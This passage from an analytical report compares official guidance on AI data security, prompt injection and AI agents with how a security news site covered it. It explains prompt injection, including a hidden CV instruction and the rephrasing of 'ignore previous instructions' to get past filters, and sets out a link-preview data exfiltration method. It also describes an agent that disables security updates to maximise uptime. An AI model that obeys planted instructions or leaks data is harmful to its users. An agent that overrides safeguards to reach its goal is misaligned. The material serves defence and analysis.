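5. Classify data by sensitivity and restrict access to match. A model's output should normally get the same classification as its input.
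6. Encrypt data in storage, in transit and during processing.
7. Store it on devices that meet the US federal standard for encryption modules.
8. Protect privacy, for example by replacing personal details with realistic false ones. Some of these techniques need a lot of computing power or make the model less accurate.
9. Erase drives securely before reusing or discarding them.
10. Reassess the risks regularly.

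Most of these measures would suit a payroll database just as well. They keep data secret or prevent changes to it, and only the first measure directly addresses whether the data was correct to begin with.

### What a hash and a signature can prove

Suppose the water company buys a file of 50,000 past sensor readings to train its contamination detector. A laboratory has labelled each reading "safe" or "contaminated". Before sending the file, the laboratory computes its hash, a code beginning with, say, 7c1e, and publishes the code on its website.

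Before the file arrives, an attacker changes one label from "contaminated" to "safe". The company hashes the file it received and gets a code that begins with b94a. This doesn't match the original code, so the company throws the file away. Changing even one character produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to alter a file without changing the code from a sound hash function. The mismatch shows that the file changed, but not which label was altered.

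An attacker who can also get into the laboratory's website could replace the published code with b94a, and the check would then pass. A digital signature prevents this. The laboratory uses a secret key to turn the hash into a signature, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. Without the secret key, the attacker can't create a signature for the altered file that passes this check, provided that the company has the genuine public key. The agencies recommend using trusted certificate authorities, which are organisations that vouch for who owns a key.

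| What happened to the file | Hash check | Signature check |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Passes | Passes |
| Someone changed a label after signing | Fails | Fails |
| Someone changed a label and replaced the published hash | Passes | Fails |
| A label was already wrong when the laboratory signed | Passes | Passes |

The last row is the important one for data poisoning. If a faulty instrument or a bribed technician labeled a contaminated reading "safe" before the laboratory signed the file, the signature will still be valid. Both checks compare the file only with an earlier version of itself, so they can't detect this error. To find the bad label, the company would have to retest some samples, get a second laboratory's results or look for readings that don't fit the rest. The agencies acknowledge this limit for a related technique, signed records of how an image or video was made, which they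 say cannot show whether the content is true.

### Whether The Hacker News covered it

The Hacker News appears to have published no separate report on the data guidance, which came out in the US on Thursday, 22 May 2025. The obvious place for a short mention was the site's roundup the following Monday, but The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2025) does not include the guidance among its lead stories or the first 16 shorter items below them.

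Lakshmanan may not have written the 26 May recap, which has no confirmed byline, though *Infosec bits for 2025 week 21* (Siwela, 2025) credits him with the previous week's. His known stories from May, on subjects such as sanctions, phishing and a password feature in Chrome, don't cover the guidance.

The site was still covering official advice and AI. The same recap reports a joint alert about Russian hacking of logistics companies, a CISA warning to cloud software firms and an FBI warning about criminals who imitate officials with AI-generated voices. It also describes an indirect prompt injection flaw in GitLab's AI coding assistant. Each of those stories involves an attack or a newly discovered flaw, while the data guidance lists precautions against problems that might occur. That may be why the site left the guidance out, but one week's selection is weak evidence, and an editor could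 have missed it.

The subject did suit the site's readers. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommended the guidance to infrastructure operators, among others, and The Hacker News had written about those operators a year earlier. *AI and Data Security* (2025), from the trade outlet SecureWorld, covered the document on 19 June, four weeks after its release. The Hacker News may also have mentioned it in a later recap.

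## December 2025 to 2026: prompt injection and AI agents

### Why a database is easier to protect than a language model

The 2023 guidelines mentioned prompt injection once, in a list of examples. On 8 December 2025 the NCSC published a post about it, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, its technical director for platforms research. (The NCSC does not disclose most of its staff's surnames.) He argued that many security engineers misunderstood prompt injection because it looked like SQL injection, an older attack they knew how to stop.

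Programs use a language called SQL to send commands to many databases. Suppose the furniture shop's website has a box where customers type an order number. The shop's program pastes the number into a command such as `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = 1041`, and the database returns that order. If an attacker types `1041 OR 1=1` instead, the database returns every order, because 1 always equals 1 and the condition is therefore true for all of them. The box was meant for data, but the database carried out part of the attacker's text as an instruction.

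Developers prevent this with a parameterised query. The shop's program sends the command with a placeholder for the customer's text, which it sends separately. The database has already parsed the command when it fills in the text, so it can only compare the text with its order numbers, and `1041 OR 1=1` matches none of them. The protection works whatever the attacker types, so developers don't have to anticipate specific attacks.

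A language model has no such gap. It receives everything as one series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts which token is likely to come next. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line telling the model to approve it for interview. The model processes the CV and the recruiter's request as the same kind of text. Developers can label the CV as data, train the model to prioritize its owner's instructions, or scan for suspicious text. These measures make an attack less likely to work, but none of them enforces the separation as a database does. For example, an attacker can get past a filter that blocks "ignore previous instructions" by rephrasing it.

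David C therefore suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority tricks into acting for them. A designer who accepts this view assumes that some attacks will succeed and asks what the deceived model could do next. In the worst case, the attacker can do anything the model's tools allow. If ordinary code limits the shop's chatbot to looking up the logged-in customer's orders, a successful attack may produce nothing worse than a silly answer, but if the chatbot can send refunds to any account, the attack could cost the shop money.

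His main advice is to rely on "deterministic" safeguards, meaning fixed rules outside the model that apply whatever the model produces. He also likes a rule from an online discussion that a model should have only a person's permissions while it is processing that person's text. A stranger who emails the furniture shop can't issue a refund, so the model shouldn't be able to issue one while it is reading the stranger's email.

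The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* noted that that rule's author expected it to "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". People want an email agent, for example, largely so that it can act on messages from outside. David C accepts that some uses may have to be abandoned, and writes that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

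His case is strongest as a claim about models. It doesn't show that every system containing a model is insecure, and he cites 2025 work by researchers at Google and ETH on designs that limit the damage. His forecast is more speculative. He fears that as companies add language models to most of their software, there will be a wave of breaches like the one from SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves.

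### Two paragraphs at the end of the Chrome report

The Hacker News covered the NCSC's post in the last two paragraphs of a report about Google's Chrome browser. Google had announced new defences on the same Monday for an AI agent that browses the web on a user's behalf. The report has fifteen paragraphs on Google and three on the research firm Gartner, which told companies to block AI browsers for the foreseeable future.

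The first of these contains two mistakes. It calls the UK's National Cyber Security Centre the "U.S. National Cyber Security Centre", which might lead American readers to look for advice from the wrong government. It also misreports how certain David C was. David C was sure that language models are vulnerable to prompt injection but less sure that the problem was permanent, writing that it "may never be totally mitigated". The Hacker News wrote that models "may suffer" from prompt injection and that the problem "can never be resolved in its entirety".

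David C isn't consistent. He writes in one place that "the risk can't be mitigated" and in another that security teams should expect some risk to remain. But in his summary he returns to "a good chance", the wording The Record used. The difference hardly matters to the furniture shop, which has to plan for successful attacks either way. It matters more to somebody deciding whether to pay for research into a cure.

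The other paragraph is much better. It quotes David C's premise, that models enforce no boundary between instructions and data, and his conclusion, that designers should concentrate on constraining what the system does. But the two sentences come from different parts of his post, and readers have to work out the missing step between them, that a deceived model lets the attacker use its tools. It also omits the comparison with SQL, which would have helped the many readers who know databases.

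The report already contained good examples of the advice. Chrome restricts which sites the agent may read and which it may click or type on, so a deceived agent can't send data to arbitrary websites. It also asks the user before making a purchase or payment or sending a message. Both measures limit the harm from a successful attack. Google's classifier, which checks pages for hidden instructions, is meant to prevent attacks from succeeding, and David C would put less trust in it.

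The User Alignment Critic, a second model that can veto the agent's proposed actions, is harder to classify. It sees only a description of each action, not the web page, so text on the page can't reach it directly. But it is still a model, and David C asked for safeguards that don't depend on one. Google offered up to $20,000 to anyone who could break through its defences, so it evidently didn't consider the problem solved either. The Hacker News described these features clearly but did not use the NCSC's argument to compare them.

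### CNCERT's warning about OpenClaw

OpenClaw gives its agent far more freedom than Chrome does. It runs on the user's computer, takes instructions in everyday language, and can read local files and connect to outside services. On 10 March 2026, CNCERT warned that this access, combined with weak default settings, could let an attacker take control of the computer. Francis Fong, a Hong Kong technology expert, wrote that major cloud platforms were offering one-click installation of OpenClaw at the time.

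The Hacker News reported the warning four days later and included all four of CNCERT's specific concerns:

- A web page may contain hidden instructions that make the agent leak sensitive information.
- The agent may misunderstand its user and permanently delete something important.
- Attackers may publish malicious "skills", which are add-ons that users download from sites such as ClawHub. Fong wrote that some were already in circulation.
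- Attackers may use published flaws in OpenClaw itself.

The report then advises users to strengthen their network controls and block access from the internet to OpenClaw's management port (the channel for controlling it). It also recommends running the agent in a container, which walls it off from the rest of the computer, and not storing passwords as readable text. Users should get skills only from trusted channels and turn off automatic updates for them, but keep OpenClaw itself up to date. The advice on updates differs because new versions of OpenClaw fix known flaws, whereas an attacker who takes over a popular skill could send malware to its users as an update.

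This list is far more useful than the November 2023 report's advice that companies "safeguard their supply chains", because an OpenClaw user could start on it immediately. CNCERT's task was easier than writing the 2023 guidelines, since it covered one program with known settings, but The Hacker News also chose to pass on the details. It wrote that users "are advised" to take these steps, without naming the adviser. The source is probably CNCERT, since the advice comes straight after a quotation from it.

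The steps work better against malicious skills and known flaws than against hidden instructions and accidents. A container protects the files outside it, but the user has to give the agent access to whatever it works on, so an agent that manages a mailbox can still leak or delete the mailbox. Backups or a rule that the agent must ask before deleting anything would help with deletions, but the list includes neither.

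### What came from CNCERT and what came from others

About half of the report comes from other sources.

| Material in the report | Source |
|---|---|
| Weak default settings, the four concerns, the danger to finance and energy companies | CNCERT |
| Hidden instructions that influence hiring, advertising checks or search rankings | None named |
| Attackers adding social engineering, the tricks used to manipulate people, to prompt injection | OpenAI |
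| Data leaks through link previews | PromptArmor, an AI security company |
| Fake OpenClaw installers containing malware | Huntress, a security company |
| Restrictions on OpenClaw at state employers | Bloomberg |

PromptArmor found that a deceived agent can leak a user's private data just by posting a link. Many people give OpenClaw its orders through a messaging app such as Telegram or Discord, which may fetch the page behind a link to show a preview. An attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, telling it to write a link to the attacker's website with the user's private data added to the end of the address. When the agent posts the link in its reply, the app requests the preview and so sends the address, including the data, to the attacker's server without the user clicking on anything.

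A container would probably not prevent this, because the agent only writes a message, which is its job. Turning off link previews would close this particular route. The Hacker News did not suggest this, although it cited the finding to show that the risk was "not hypothetical".

Huntress described an attack on people trying to install OpenClaw. Criminals put fake installers on the code-sharing site GitHub, and one became the top suggestion in Bing's AI search for the Windows version. The countermeasures cover where to get skills but not where to get OpenClaw itself, so a reader could follow all of them on a machine that a fake installer had already infected.

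Bloomberg reported China's workplace restrictions on OpenClaw, which reportedly extended to the families of military personnel. Without this context, CNCERT's warning might look like routine advice. The Hacker News calls the measure a move to "restrict" in one sentence and a "ban" in the next.

The Hacker News names nearly all of these sources, so a careful reader can tell them apart. That is harder in ThaiCERT's *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026), a shortened version of the report that Thailand's computer emergency team published two days later. It lists the Hacker News report as its only source. ThaiCERT opens with CNCERT's warning and then describes the link preview attack without mentioning PromptArmor, so the attack looks like CNCERT's discovery. It also credits the countermeasures to "security experts" and describes the move to restrict OpenClaw as a reported ban. ThaiCERT seems to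 have learned of another government's warning from a trade news site, and the site's choice of what to put next to that warning affected the official advice that Thai readers received.

### The Five Eyes guidance on agents

Seven weeks after the OpenClaw warning, on 1 May 2026, CISA and its partners released guidance for organisations that build, sell or run agents of any make. The law firm behind Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) described it as the first cybersecurity guidance from the Five Eyes countries specifically about agents. In the full text, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the agencies divide the risks into five categories:

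- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task requires, or when an attacker steals its identity.
- Design and configuration risks come from a poor setup. A system might check an agent's permissions once, when it starts, and go on relying on that answer after circumstances have changed.
- Behaviour risks include agents that pursue a goal in a way nobody wanted. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require a restart.
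- Structural risks come from connecting many agents and tools. One agent invents a fact, the next accepts it as true, and the mistake spreads.
- Accountability risks arise when several agents contribute to a decision, such as approving a payment, and nobody can work out afterwards which of them went wrong.

The agencies illustrate excess privilege with an organisation that uses an agent to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. For convenience, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only when it installs the agent. Other agents gradually come to rely on its decisions. An attacker then breaks into one of the agent's tools, which was considered low-risk, and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. No alarm goes off, and the logs look normal because the agent's own account carried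 out every action.

This is another example of the confused deputy that David C described, and the agencies use the same term. The organisation's main mistake was to judge the tool by what it could do rather than by what the agent behind it could do. Several of the agencies' recommendations would have reduced the damage. The agent could have had permission to read contracts but not change them, a person could have approved each large payment, and the system could have checked the agent's authority at every request. The agencies also want the system's designers or operators to decide which actions need human approval, because an agent that decides for itself could be manipulated into skipping that step.

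Their general advice is stricter than anything in the earlier joint documents. Organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They should also consider whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping the task may be safer. Until standards and testing methods improve, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and prioritise being able to undo an action over efficiency.

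The limit to low-risk tasks fits poorly with the rest of the document. The agencies first note that agents already support "mission-critical capabilities" in infrastructure and defence, and later recommend that several agents and a person agree before any high-stakes action. They seem to expect many readers to ignore the limit, and to want to give those readers some protection anyway. That is realistic, but a manager in a hurry could take the later measures as permission to use agents for high-stakes tasks.

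### Coverage of the 2026 guidance

Bloomberg Law's *Cybersecurity Agencies Worldwide Warn About Agentic AI Risks* (2026) appeared on the day the Five Eyes guidance was released. The Hacker News appears to have published no report on the guidance, under Lakshmanan's name or anyone else's. The introductions to its weekly bulletins of 7 and 14 May, collected on The Hacker News' *Threatsday Bulletin* page, don't mention it, and neither do the five articles listed in June under The Hacker News' *Agentic AI* category. This evidence is not conclusive, because the bulletins contain many short items below their introductions and the category page is incomplete, omitting even the site's own OpenClaw report.

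Lakshmanan was working at the time. A digest from SANReN CSIRT, the security team of South Africa's research network, credits him with a report on a Palo Alto Networks flaw that attackers were already exploiting. His bulletin of 21 May included the NCSC's shorter guidance on agents and quoted its warning that if an agent is "over-privileged or poorly designed", one failure can quickly become a serious incident. He chose the quotation well, because excess privilege is also the main concern of the longer Five Eyes guidance. But the item gives no practical measures and does not mention limiting agents to low-risk tasks. It also does not mention the Five Eyes guidance, which covers both.

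The same bulletin includes an item, about six times as long, on attackers who used AI agents against organisations in Latin America. It covers break-ins at six Mexican government bodies and a failed attempt to reach a water utility's control systems. Lakshmanan had more to report there, including the dates of the Mexican break-ins and findings from several security companies. But the two items concern different dangers, since restricting the permissions of a company's own agent does little to stop a criminal who uses a different one.

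In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. It describes ten voluntary practices that developers and testers of highly capable agents can use to handle incidents in which an agent does not act as intended or authorised. Townsend (2026) covered it for SecurityWeek on 20 October in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*.

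The Hacker News appears not to have reported it, but on 13 November the site published an article on a closely related question, how a company can stop an agent that has gone wrong. The article opens with a customer support ticket whose hidden instructions lead an agent to export private records, and it cites an October roundup of incidents from the OWASP GenAI Security Project, an industry group.
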